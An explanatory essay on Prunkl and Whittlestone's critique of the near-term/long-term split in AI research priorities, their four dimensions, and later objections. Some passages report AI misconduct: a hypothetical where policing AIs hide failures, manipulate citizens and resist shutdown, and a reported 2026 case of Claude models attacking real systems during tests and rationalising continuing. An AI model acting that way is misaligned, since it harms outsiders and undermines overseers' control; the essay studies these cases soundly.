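# Prunkl and Whittlestone on the near-term/long-term split in AI research priorities

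## What was the near-term/long-term split, and what did the authors think was wrong with it?

People who study the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on society often divide the problems they work on into "near-term" and "long-term". Near-term problems include biased algorithms and crashes involving self-driving cars. The main long-term problem is the chance that humans will lose control of machines far more capable than today's. By the late 2010s, people used the split to describe research topics and, just as often, to say which camp a researcher belonged to.

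*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) argues against relying so heavily on the labels "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone presented the six-page paper in New York in February 2020 at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. Carina Prunkl then worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which had a reputation for long-term work, and Jess Whittlestone worked at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. By 2023, Whittlestone was head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Prunkl was one of the two lead writers of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026).

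Prunkl and Whittlestone argue that "near-term" and "long-term" conflate four separate matters, and that researchers who rely on these terms lose information and misjudge one another. They call the whole field "AI ethics and society", which covers everyone trying to make AI safe and beneficial, including people who would call their own work AI safety.

### What the labels covered

In the usage that Prunkl and Whittlestone surveyed, near-term issues were those that society already faced or would face very soon, such as data privacy, algorithmic bias, self-driving car accidents and autonomous weapons. The label also implied more than timing. Prunkl and Whittlestone noted that these issues are concrete and already fairly well understood, and that they mostly come from recent progress in machine learning, which had put narrow, specialised systems to work in areas like medical diagnosis and predictive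 policing.

"Long-term" was used more loosely. Some writers meant issues that would arise far in the future, while others meant issues that very advanced AI would raise, whenever it came. The usual example was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities at or above the human level rather than skill at one task. Writers who discussed AGI also discussed existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A 2016 White House report used the phrase "long-term concerns of AGI", which Prunkl and Whittlestone read as implicitly equating long-term issues with AGI issues. Later, writers also used the label for consequences that last a long time, such as the effects of powerful AI on international security.

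Two research communities grew up around these issues, and the labels fit them only roughly. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, who measured how seldom the two groups write papers together, trace AI safety to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky and their worries about machines smarter than people. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned those worries into five engineering problems:

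- unwanted side effects
- reward hacking, where a system earns its score without doing what its designers wanted
- oversight of systems whose work people cannot easily check
- safe exploration
- robustness when conditions differ from those in training

AI ethics instead grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Its researchers work on fairness, accountability and transparency in systems already in use. When a system does harm, they tend to look for older inequalities that the system has absorbed and spread, while safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective.

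Each side also faces a recurring criticism, according to Roytburg and Miller. Critics of AI safety object that work on improbable catastrophes takes talent, money and attention away from harms that marginalised people suffer now. Critics of AI ethics object that a call for "justice" gives engineers little to implement.

### How the quarrel grew, and three attempts to settle it

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had already named the two camps in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He called them "presentists", who want attention to go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who want it to go to AI that could transform the world. He traces the futurists back to the field's early days, when the mathematician I. J. Good warned in 1965 that self-improving machines might far surpass human intelligence. When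 the early predictions of human-level machines failed, most researchers moved from general systems to narrow ones, and speculation about general systems came to look disreputable.

Two developments in the 2010s reopened the debate. Deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, began to work very well, which gave people more present-day applications to worry about and made the more ambitious forecasts more plausible. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) also led people to take the futurists more seriously. In the backlash that followed, Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, wrote in *The New York Times* in 2016 that the talk of existential threat was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", and the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

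Baum thought presentists and futurists could stop fighting if people were grouped by motive instead of time horizon. He observed that some futurists simply want to build a thinking machine, while others have an ethical concern for future generations and focus on AI because it might affect so many of them. Presentists divide in a similar way, between people absorbed in the technology and people who care what it does to society. He therefore proposed regrouping both factions into "intellectualists", who want AI for its own sake, and "societalists", who want it for its effects on society. Societalists could cooperate whatever their time horizon, and he suggested three joint projects for them: making it normal for AI researchers to care about social effects, doing technical research that applies to present and future systems alike, and building policy expertise and institutions that would outlast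 today's technology.

A presentist might notice that part of this plan is recruitment. Baum recommends raising near-term issues first because people are easier to persuade about them, and expects some of the people these issues attract to reflect on the ethics and come to care about the long term.

Viktoriya Krakovna's *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* (2018) responded to the charge of distraction by considering whether the two kinds of work compete for media attention, money or people. On media attention, Krakovna largely agreed with the critics, because coverage of advanced AI had been so alarmist that journalists would do better to drop superintelligence and write about today's systems. Krakovna saw little trade-off in money, since donors such as Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, gave to advanced AI safety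 because it interested them and would not otherwise have given that money to work on bias. There was little trade-off in people either, since the field was still tiny and drew people with different motives. Krakovna also found some real overlap between the two kinds of work, for instance in research on how to interpret what a model is doing.

The essay gives no figures, and its answers on funding and talent depend on conditions in 2018. A field can draw many researchers away from a neighbouring one only if it is large, so the argument needs to be checked again whenever budgets change.

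In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, a two-page comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the divide a mistake because the issues are connected. They argued that people concerned with the long term should look at present work, since the research directions, policies and collaborations that take shape now could affect outcomes much later. They added that people concerned with the present could use the other side's forecasting and contingency planning.

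Baum wanted new alliances, Krakovna wanted to show that neither existing camp was taking resources from the other, and Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh wanted researchers in the two camps to read each other's work. All of these proposals largely accepted the existing division of issues into two sets. Prunkl and Whittlestone started by examining what "near-term" and "long-term" meant.

### Definitions that measure different things

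Their clearest case is a 2017 careers guide, *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*. Miles Brundage, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote it for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on doing good through their work. The guide defines short-term AI policy (its phrase for what others called near-term) as the issues "society is grappling with today", and long-term policy as the issues that arise only, or much more, "when AI is much more advanced than it is today". It therefore defines short-term issues by when they arise but long-term issues by how capable the technology is.

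The two tests agree as long as advanced AI is far away. But if a human-level system were five years off, the problem of controlling it would be near-term by the calendar and long-term by Brundage's definition. Brundage recognized this difficulty and called the distinction "not very solid". He wrote that the issues on his long-term list might arrive sooner than many people expected, and that the worst economic effects of AI might take longer to appear than the safety problems. He kept the distinction as a useful preliminary sorting because most people at the time thought human-level AI unlikely in the very near future. His definition of long-term issues also included a third idea, that their consequences would be very long-lasting.

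Other writers combined different criteria. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh described short-term issues as immediate or imminent and longer-term ones as less certain, so the first category is about timing and the second is also about uncertainty. Parson, Re and colleagues (2019) at the UCLA School of Law combined timing with scale. In *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*, they saw two clusters of work, one on present or imminent applications that touch existing legal, political or social concerns, and one on "the existential risks of extreme AI advances". Across these definitions, "near-term" nearly always involves timing, while "long-term" can mean far off, advanced, uncertain, enormous or lasting.

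Prunkl and Whittlestone treat each label as covering a bundle of features. "Near-term" covers issues that current or foreseeable systems raise now or soon, at various scales, with mostly immediate consequences. "Long-term" covers issues that arise far in the future from large advances in AI, along with those likely to pose severe risks with very long-lasting consequences. This seems an accurate description of how people talked in 2020. The labels worked passably for so long because the features in each bundle often do occur together.

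### Two complaints

The first thing Prunkl and Whittlestone hold against the bundles is that they hide disagreement inside each camp. People who think advanced AI deserves priority differ over why its risks matter most and over what anyone should do about them today. On the other side, a group may work on current applications because it believes:

- that people alive now have the stronger claim on its help,
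- that advanced AI is too distant or too hard to predict, or
- that today's problems are as serious as anything to come.

Rapid progress in AI should make someone who relies on the second reason less confident in their position, but it shouldn't affect someone who relies on the first. Anyone who knows only that both are "near-term people" can't tell which reason to discuss with each of them.

Prunkl and Whittlestone also suspect that dividing AI research into near-term and long-term led researchers to neglect the issues in between. They draw on Parson and colleagues, who found a wide gap between work on immediate issues and work on existential ones, and set up their own project to work in it. Their examples include AI that coordinates economic activity on a larger scale than any present company, AI that makes some of the decisions now made by legislatures, courts and agencies, and new tools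 for influencing people in politics and commerce. In all of these, AI remains largely under human control, but the effects could be transformative. Parson and colleagues, however, attribute the gap to researchers' tendency to approach AI through their existing interests and disciplines. That tendency could have produced the gap even if nobody had used the terms "near-term" and "long-term".

Prunkl and Whittlestone's second complaint is that people who identify with one camp misread the other. Their example is a 2016 dispute between Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, and defenders of Bostrom.

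Etzioni wanted to show that experts did not regard superintelligence as a threat. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a professional association, the AAAI, wrote on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are senior figures in the field. It asked them a single question: when would we achieve superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense of an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field? Eighty replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni considered anything past 25 years beyond the foreseeable horizon, and took the result as evidence against Bostrom.

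The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to Etzioni that November in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Dafoe and Russell (2016) wrote that Bostrom's case does not depend on an early date. Bostrom had said in his book that an imminent breakthrough was "no part of the argument". He argued that a superintelligent machine could do unlimited damage and that preparation should begin well in advance, and both claims can be true even if the machine is 50 years away. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, so Etzioni had counted him as unworried even though he was publicly worried. Dafoe and Russell also pointed out that Etzioni had not asked respondents about danger, whereas Bostrom had in his survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied to Bostrom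 gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity.

Etzioni's published response was friendly. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom, and said that claims about risk should rest on data. He did not address the point that the dates were irrelevant to the argument.

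Prunkl and Whittlestone think that Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important it was to work on the risks of superhuman AI now, and whether such work could be useful. That seems right, and it makes Etzioni's position look better than Dafoe and Russell allowed. The arrival date would matter if superhuman AI were so far off that nothing done today could help. But a poll about arrival times does not support the claim that present research cannot help.

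It is much less clear whether the two labels caused the misreading. Prunkl and Whittlestone say only that the idea of opposing camps "may lead" people into such mistakes, and a single magazine exchange could not show more than that. A critic who passed over Bostrom's disclaimer would have misread him whatever labels were in use.

Prunkl and Whittlestone write that researchers have different priorities and that some of the underlying disagreements are fundamental and worth acknowledging. Their abstract also says that ways of dividing up the research space, including this one, can be useful, but objects to the prominence this one has gained. Summaries tend to omit that qualification. Will Henshall, who profiled Whittlestone for TIME in 2023, reported that the paper argues it is unhelpful to distinguish near-term from long-term risks. But Prunkl and Whittlestone keep time horizons in two of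 their four dimensions. They want researchers who say "long-term" to specify whether they mean the technology or its effects, and to explain why it should be the priority.

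## What do they propose instead?

In place of one choice between near-term and long-term, Prunkl and Whittlestone describe four choices that people make, knowingly or not, when they pick a research topic in AI:

- Capabilities: whether to study current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether to study AI's immediate effects on society or possible effects much further in the future.
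- Certainty: whether to study issues that people already understand fairly well or more speculative ones.
- Extremity: whether to study effects of every size or give priority to those that may be very large.

All four dimensions are spectrums. A researcher might study systems a little better than today's, or effects that will take 15 years to appear. They might also take a middling position on one dimension and a strong one on another. Extremity is slightly odd because it runs from "effects of every size" to "the largest effects". Nobody gives priority to small problems, so people differ here only in how much weight they give to size.

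The four dimensions are related. Prunkl and Whittlestone point out that anyone who wants to work on the largest effects may have to accept more speculative questions. They still separate the dimensions because many views and research questions combine them in ways that don't fit "near-term" or "long-term".

### Two meanings of time, and two reasons for choosing a topic

By "near" or "long", a person might mean either the capabilities of the technology or its impacts. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that certainty and extremity, by contrast, may be best understood as motives. For example, one person studies current systems because their problems are well understood, and another studies advanced systems because the stakes could be enormous.

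Summaries of the paper often leave this structure out. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) describes a spectrum "along the lines of extremity, capability, certainty and impact". It also mentions deeper moral and factual disagreements, but a reader would still assume that the four dimensions are the same kind of measurement.

The structure matters because people can share a topic without sharing a motive. Suppose two researchers both study facial recognition. One does so because the Chinese government already uses it to watch Uighurs and other minorities. The other worries that a regime could use AI surveillance to find and suppress its opponents and so keep power for a very long time, a possibility that Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) raise in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*. Both study the same existing technology, but the first chose it because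 the harm is certain and the second because the harm could be extreme. If a government banned police from using facial recognition, the first researcher might consider the job largely done, while the second would want to know what other tools could keep a regime in power.

### A map of technology and effects

Prunkl and Whittlestone plot the two time dimensions on a diagram. The horizontal axis shows capabilities, from current systems on the left to much more advanced ones on the right. The vertical axis shows impacts, from immediate effects at the bottom to long-term effects at the top.

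Prunkl and Whittlestone describe in the text where several research groups belong on their diagram. The AI Now Institute at New York University, which studies the social consequences of AI, is at the bottom left because it works on the immediate effects of current systems. The Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the Future of Humanity Institute, runs along the top because it studies long-term effects across a range of capabilities. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence covers so much of the diagram that an outsider would learn little about it from either label, "near-term" or "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone put themselves at the upper left, the area for lasting effects of current or slightly better AI.

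Under the old labels, AI Now would be in one camp and Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI in the other. The diagram also separates them, but mainly by how far ahead they look. A study of how today's algorithms will affect inequality over 50 years would combine the technology AI Now knows best with the time horizon the Centre prefers.

Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers may neglect studies like that one. If people treat advanced technology and distant effects as the same thing, they may never ask about the distant effects of ordinary technology. Prunkl and Whittlestone's two examples are whether injustices that current algorithmic systems perpetuate could have long-lasting, even irreversible, consequences for inequality, and what will follow in the longer run from the way data-intensive applications are changing norms about privacy and personal data.

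The 2020 paper does little to explain how a present-day system could have such lasting effects. Clarke and Whittlestone's 2022 survey describes some possible mechanisms for inequality. A company with more data, computing power and talent builds better products, wins more of the market and can then acquire still more of all three. Rich countries may pull ahead of poor ones in a similar way. Marginalised groups that already suffer from discriminatory systems are also less likely to gain from advances such as personalised healthcare. Clarke and Whittlestone argue that if these trends reinforce one another, cycles of inequality could become even harder to break.

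This makes the inequality question reasonable to study, though it doesn't establish that the effects would last. Clarke and Whittlestone surveyed arguments and did not measure persistence, and they note that earlier waves of automation affected inequality in different ways. They also set a demanding standard for "long-term" by defining the far future as starting a long time, say 100 years, after someone decides to develop or deploy a system. Some changes that look historic would not meet that standard. They give the example of Edison's light bulb, which someone else would probably have invented soon afterwards, so it is unclear how much lasting influence Edison had through it.

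### The years in between

Prunkl and Whittlestone want more research on the middle of both axes. AI could advance in many ways before it comes close to AGI, and they ask which of these advances would be most likely to do harm or good. They also argue for studying effects 5 to 10 years out, which in 2020 meant 2025 to 2030.

The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* makes this case more fully, with a window of 5 to 15 years. It starts from the claim that research on existing applications tends to be reactive. Algorithmic bias and data privacy became widely accepted as serious problems only after well-publicised failures, such as racial bias in algorithms that rate prisoners for parole, and data breaches from a collaboration between the AI company DeepMind and the Royal Free Hospital in London. As AI spreads into more important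 parts of society, fixing such problems afterwards becomes less feasible. Research on human-level AI, by contrast, is so abstract that it gives little guidance on what to build or regulate today.

The effects of a young technology are hard to predict, and by the time they are obvious it is often too late to change them. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma. Effects 5 to 15 years away might be a "sweet spot", close enough to current trends for people to prepare and far enough away that nothing is entrenched yet.

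How well this works depends on whether anyone can forecast AI over such a period. Prunkl and Whittlestone acknowledge that forecasting methods need improvement, since existing ones favour either deep technical expertise or wide participation, and none is ideal for combining the two.

Baum reached a similar view in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020), which he submitted to a journal the same month that Prunkl and Whittlestone presented their paper. He argued that the medium term was neglected and might be common ground for those he called presentists and futurists.

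### Why people choose different topics

Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that earlier discussions had not explored why researchers have different priorities. Baum did sort researchers by motive in 2018, but his categories don't explain why two people who both care about society would choose different problems.

Prunkl and Whittlestone call the tension between certainty and extremity "perhaps a central driver" of the divide. The Open Philanthropy Project said that, all else equal, it was more interested in developments that "would affect more people and more deeply", and Dafoe's 2018 research agenda for the Centre for the Governance of AI had a stated "focus on extreme risks". Crawford, in her complaint about distraction, and Ng, in his joke about Mars, appeal to certainty instead. Prunkl and Whittlestone add that certainty and extremity are both matters of degree, so researchers may be able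 to find topics with fairly high stakes that connect closely enough to current trends for them to make progress.

Ng's remark contains two objections. The first is that overpopulation on Mars is speculative, since nobody has set foot there. Ng also asked how anyone could "productively worry about this problem now", which questions whether early work can achieve anything. Either objection can apply without the other. People buy insurance against a fire that will probably never happen, and a doctor may be certain of a diagnosis but have no treatment to offer. Prunkl and Whittlestone use the remark to illustrate both objections, and someone replying to Ng would need to know which one mattered more.

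Moral views also affect what people study. Some people think we have a special obligation to people alive today over future generations. Others think helping the worst off should come first. Prunkl and Whittlestone expect the second group to choose work on global fairness or social justice, whatever they think about certainty and extremity.

The remaining disagreements are factual, and Prunkl and Whittlestone mention several. One is about how fast and how smoothly AI will improve. Preparing for advanced systems is urgent if AI is about to improve very quickly or in sudden jumps, while slow, gradual progress would give society time to deal with today's problems first. People also disagree about how serious the risks are, for example how much damage the loss of privacy would do over the long run, or how likely advanced AI is to pose an existential threat. Another disagreement is about how far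 anyone can forecast or influence what happens.

These beliefs can lead people with the same values to choose different work. For example, two researchers who care as much about future generations as about people alive today might disagree about whether to study advanced AI, because one expects it in 10 years and the other in 100. People with different values can also choose the same work because of these beliefs.

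### Three research questions, placed on all four dimensions

The table places three research questions as they might have looked in early 2020, to show what the labels "near-term" and "long-term" leave out. The placements are illustrative. Prunkl and Whittlestone did not make them, and a specialist could reasonably move some of them.

| Question | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity | Old label |
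|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a tool that rates prisoners for parole racially biased? | Current | Immediate | Fairly well understood | Grave for the prisoners, limited in scale | Near-term |
| How will data-hungry AI change privacy norms over several decades? | Current or slightly better | Decades away | Uncertain, though the trend has begun | Possibly large | Either |
| Could people lose control of advanced AI? | Much more advanced | Far off and possibly permanent | Speculative | Among the largest possible | Long-term |

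The old labels work for the parole and loss-of-control questions, which differ on every dimension, but not for the privacy question. If a funder labels it "near-term" because the technology exists, people who care about lasting effects may never look at it. If the funder labels it "long-term" because the effects take decades, people who think AGI is a fantasy may dismiss it, even though the question doesn't depend on AGI.

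A small change in wording can also turn a question about an AI system's immediate effects into one about its lasting effects. For example, a researcher could ask whether a parole tool is biased this year, or whether its biased scores will keep some communities poor for generations. The second question is much closer to what Prunkl and Whittlestone wanted to study. Knowing which system someone studies therefore isn't enough to tell whether the research is about immediate or lasting effects.

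Clarke and Whittlestone show how loss of control could arise in law enforcement, using an example based on a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. A society hands law enforcement over to AI systems trained to minimise reported crime. At first, reported crime falls because the systems make better and faster decisions than people. The society comes to depend on them and trains fewer humans for the work. As the systems grow more sophisticated, they also lower the figure by hiding their failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens. Eventually they may resist attempts to shut them down, because reported crime would rise if people took back control.

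Clarke and Whittlestone add that predictive policing algorithms already fail in this way on a smaller scale, since they too aim at reported crime when actual crime is what matters. So part of the loss-of-control question has a present-day counterpart in criminal justice, the same field as the parole question. Anyone who had put loss of control under "long-term" and parole under "near-term" could easily miss the connection. The table would not show it either, because its four dimensions cover a problem's timing, certainty and size but not its cause.

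### What they ask researchers to do

Prunkl and Whittlestone end with three recommendations. Researchers who use "near-term" or "long-term" should specify which sense they mean and acknowledge that both senses are matters of degree.

Prunkl and Whittlestone also want researchers to state the assumptions behind their priorities. They praise the preface to Dafoe's agenda for saying openly that it concerns extreme risks from advanced AI, but think Dafoe could have gone on to explain why. Parson and colleagues come closer to this proposal, explaining that they worked in the middle range because their expertise was most relevant there and the area was getting less attention than others.

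Finally, Prunkl and Whittlestone ask people to try to understand why others have chosen different priorities. Conferences, workshops and journals could help by giving researchers somewhere to debate their fundamental disagreements. This is the most demanding recommendation because it requires someone in the other camp who is willing to explain their views, whereas a researcher can define "long-term" alone.

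Prunkl and Whittlestone hope for three benefits. Researchers would collaborate more and be less hostile to one another, though they could still disagree. Their research agendas would be more coherent because they would have thought harder about their priorities. They would also discover neglected topics that fit neither the near-term nor the long-term category. The paper offers no evidence that clearer language would reduce hostility, and researchers who fully understand each other's moral views may still compete for the same grants.

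The hope of finding neglected topics is easier to check, and Whittlestone's later work with Clarke gives it some support. They organised their survey by the areas where AI might have lasting effects: science, cooperation, power, how people produce and judge information, and the values that guide humanity's future. This lets each part cover both existing and much more advanced systems. In the part on power, they found very little research on how AI could lastingly reduce inequality, and said this needed more attention.

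## Does the scheme hold up, and what does it leave out?

Prunkl and Whittlestone claimed that four dimensions describe research priorities better than "near-term" and "long-term" do. They also hoped that researchers who spelled out their priorities would be less hostile to one another. They could be wrong about one and right about the other. Objections about how long effects last and how fast AI improves apply to the dimensions. The charge that existential risk distracts people from present harms applies only to the hope for less conflict, because a researcher could accept all four dimensions and still make the charge.

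### How long is "long-lasting"?

Prunkl and Whittlestone accept that capabilities and impacts are related. Longtermists, who give great weight to how our actions affect the far future, have reason to think the link is much tighter than the paper suggests. To them, a "very long-lasting" effect lasts at least centuries and perhaps millions of years. An AI system that took control away from humans could obviously have such an effect, but it is much harder to see how a biased algorithm or a new norm about personal data could. If there is no plausible way for such things to have effects that last this long, the upper left of the diagram, where Prunkl and Whittlestone put their own research, is nearly empty.

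Prunkl and Whittlestone may have meant decades by "long-term" impacts, or a century or two. The paper puts "medium-term" impacts at 5 to 10 years and gives no figure for anything longer. But agreeing on a figure would not end the dispute. A longtermist could grant that today's algorithms will affect society for decades and still not mind that few people study this, because effects that last only decades are not why longtermists work on AI.

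The impacts dimension adds to the confusion. Prunkl and Whittlestone list when an issue arises and how long its consequences last as separate ideas that the old labels mix together, but their four dimensions put both under impacts. An effect can begin today and last 500 years, or begin in 50 years and end within a decade, yet the diagram has only one axis for timing and duration. Splitting that axis would have shown where the disagreement lies, since longtermists accept that current systems have effects now but doubt that those effects will persist.

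By 2022 Whittlestone had adopted a standard close to the longtermists', and Clarke and Whittlestone found "little analysis" of the long-term impacts of AI-driven inequality. So the doubt about persistence was still reasonable two years after the original paper.

### Could smaller harms add up to a catastrophe?

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes the kind of mechanism longtermists ask for. Most writing on existential risk from AI assumes what Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe from which humanity cannot recover. Kasirzadeh's alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until an event that a more resilient society would have survived causes permanent collapse.

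The argument uses systems analysis, which researchers also use to study financial crises and power-grid failures. A small disturbance spreads along the connections between systems, grows through feedback and, past some threshold, pushes the whole system into a different state. One of Kasirzadeh's feedback loops starts when a government increases surveillance. Citizens resist, the government responds with more surveillance, and democratic institutions weaken.

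Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. By then, fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and networks of hacked household devices attack infrastructure. Society survives all of this, but then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse, and people who no longer trust what they read or hear turn on one another. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

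This answers part of the objection. Nothing in the scenario requires superintelligence, so AI might have very long-lasting effects without it. But the AI systems in Kasirzadeh's 2040 maintain and optimise themselves, which puts them well beyond anything that existed in 2020. The scenario belongs somewhere in the middle of the capabilities axis on Prunkl and Whittlestone's diagram, and it gives little support to their claim about the systems of their own day.

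It is harder to show that a collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 showed. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to be global but a weak reason to expect it to be permanent, and the pandemic is an awkward example because most economies recovered within a few years. Kasirzadeh also leaves open where the critical thresholds lie and how to estimate the chance that small harms will combine, and suggests computer simulations as a next step.

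Other philosophers have begun to use the distinction. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh draws on it to argue that a model of AI risk by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne needs to allow for more ways an existential threat could arise.

A different reply is that today's AI could add to existential risk without itself causing a permanent collapse. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, use the philosopher Toby Ord's concept of a risk factor, which is something that may not be an existential risk itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one. War between great powers is the usual example. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe several ways existing AI could be a risk factor. Competition between states could lead developers to cut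 corners on safety, and those habits might persist until someone builds AGI. Social media algorithms that promote falsehoods could weaken the response to a pandemic.

This seems the better answer to the longtermist. Current AI only has to change the odds of a catastrophe that longtermists already regard as permanent, so nobody has to show that an algorithm's effects will last for centuries. How much AI changes the odds is unknown, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call comparisons based on their diagram "speculative at best". Their tentative ranking gives only weak support to Prunkl and Whittlestone's privacy example. They rank tension between states first, because it bears on five of their six sources of existential risk, and surveillance of citizens lower, because it bears only on the risk of a stable repressive regime.

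Some research therefore does fall in the upper left of the diagram, but the case for doing it is weaker than the 2020 paper implied. Anyone who makes that case to a longtermist has to explain which catastrophe becomes more likely, and how.

### A disputed name and a disputed motive

Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper is about misleading labels, yet it uses an odd one, "AI ethics and society", for the whole field. The phrase suits a conference, but it does not obviously cover technical safety work, such as finding out whether a model has learned the goal its designers intended. The word "society" also adds little, since nobody says "bioengineering and society" to point out that bioengineering affects people.

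Prunkl and Whittlestone's definition includes technical solutions, so the complaint is about the name, not the four dimensions. Obvious substitutes such as "AI alignment" or "AI safety and governance" have the opposite problem, because many people who study discrimination would not recognise their work in them. Still, using a name that sounds like one of the two communities makes it harder for the paper to reconcile them.

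Another objection is that people who put the worst off first could just as consistently work on existential risk as on fairness or social justice, which Prunkl and Whittlestone expect them to choose. They might count future people equally with present ones and think dying is worse for a person than the hardships that fairness work relieves. Or they might think some work on existential risk could prevent a lasting totalitarian regime, under which a great many people would suffer as badly as the worst off do now.

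The objection is logically correct, but Prunkl and Whittlestone said only that such a person was "likely" to choose fairness, which may be true of most people with this moral view. The objection does show that a moral view does not determine a research topic without further beliefs about whose welfare counts and what AI might do. That would give researchers even more reason to state those beliefs, as Prunkl and Whittlestone recommend.

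### Topics change places as AI improves

The meanings of "current" and "much more advanced" depend on the date, so a research question can move along the capabilities dimension while its wording stays the same. One example is the question of whether an AI system working alone on a task would harm outsiders and explain away the signs that the harm was real.

In early 2020, when AI systems were still narrow and specialised, this was a question about future technology. Researchers already knew that AI systems could pursue the wrong objective, but even in 2022 Clarke and Whittlestone wrote that such failures looked like "amusing anecdotes rather than world-ending disasters".

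In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were instructed to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target machine and told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) that Anthropic began looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during testing. Infosecurity Magazine noted that Anthropic's first search of 141,000 transcripts missed the fourth case.

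In July, Anthropic first described these as closer to operational failures and said Claude had attacked real targets because it mistook them for part of the simulation. By September, it instead attributed the behaviour to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which models interpreted the evidence in whatever way justified continuing. Investigators re-ran parts of the episode with the most worrying model and made it clearer that the surroundings were real. This made little difference until the evidence was unambiguous, when the model stopped.

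The table compares where the question might reasonably have stood on the four dimensions at the two dates.

| Dimension | Early 2020 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Much more advanced than current AI | Current AI |
| Impacts | Years away | Already occurring |
| Certainty | Speculative | Documented, but with causes only partly understood |
| Extremity | Possibly very large | Limited so far, possibly very large with more capable systems |

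The question has moved furthest on capabilities and least on extremity. The models ran without the cyber safeguards that released versions have, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goals beyond the assigned task, so the incidents don't prove that AI will take over. Anyone who studied this behaviour in 2020 because of what much more capable systems might do could give the same reason today.

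Whatever its merits in 2015, Ng's claim that nobody could work productively on the risks of advanced AI no longer applies to this problem, because researchers can now reproduce the behaviour and test remedies. Someone who gives priority to people alive today also has a new reason to care about it, since the companies whose systems Claude entered were real.

The case also exposes a weakness in the certainty dimension, which treats being certain and being well understood as one quality. Nobody now doubts that this behaviour occurs, but Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning, and its pre-release tests had not shown how severe the problem was. A problem can therefore be certain to exist but poorly understood, so a researcher looking for "certain" problems would have to say whether they meant certain to exist or well understood.

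A placement on the capabilities dimension needs a date or a description of what the system can do, such as "AI that can work unsupervised for a day", because the meaning of "advanced AI" will have changed by 2030. The old "near-term" and "long-term" labels are even less suited to a topic that was long-term in 2020 and urgent six years later.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite Prunkl and Whittlestone as critics of the near-term/long-term split, but reply that the terms are useful if defined precisely. They adopt Baum's definitions, under which long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence and near-term AI either already exists or is under active development with a clear path to deployment. Only the second definition depends on the date, so a human-level system will be both near-term and long-term once a company is developing it and has a clear path to releasing it.

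### What clearer terms cannot settle

Some critics object to talk of existential risk because of what they think it does to everything else. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out this argument in full, drawing on opinion pieces and interviews. Prunkl is one of the seven co-authors. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk has four effects:

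- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It allows companies to steer public debate towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to legislate for future systems.

A second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so the question is whether they are true.

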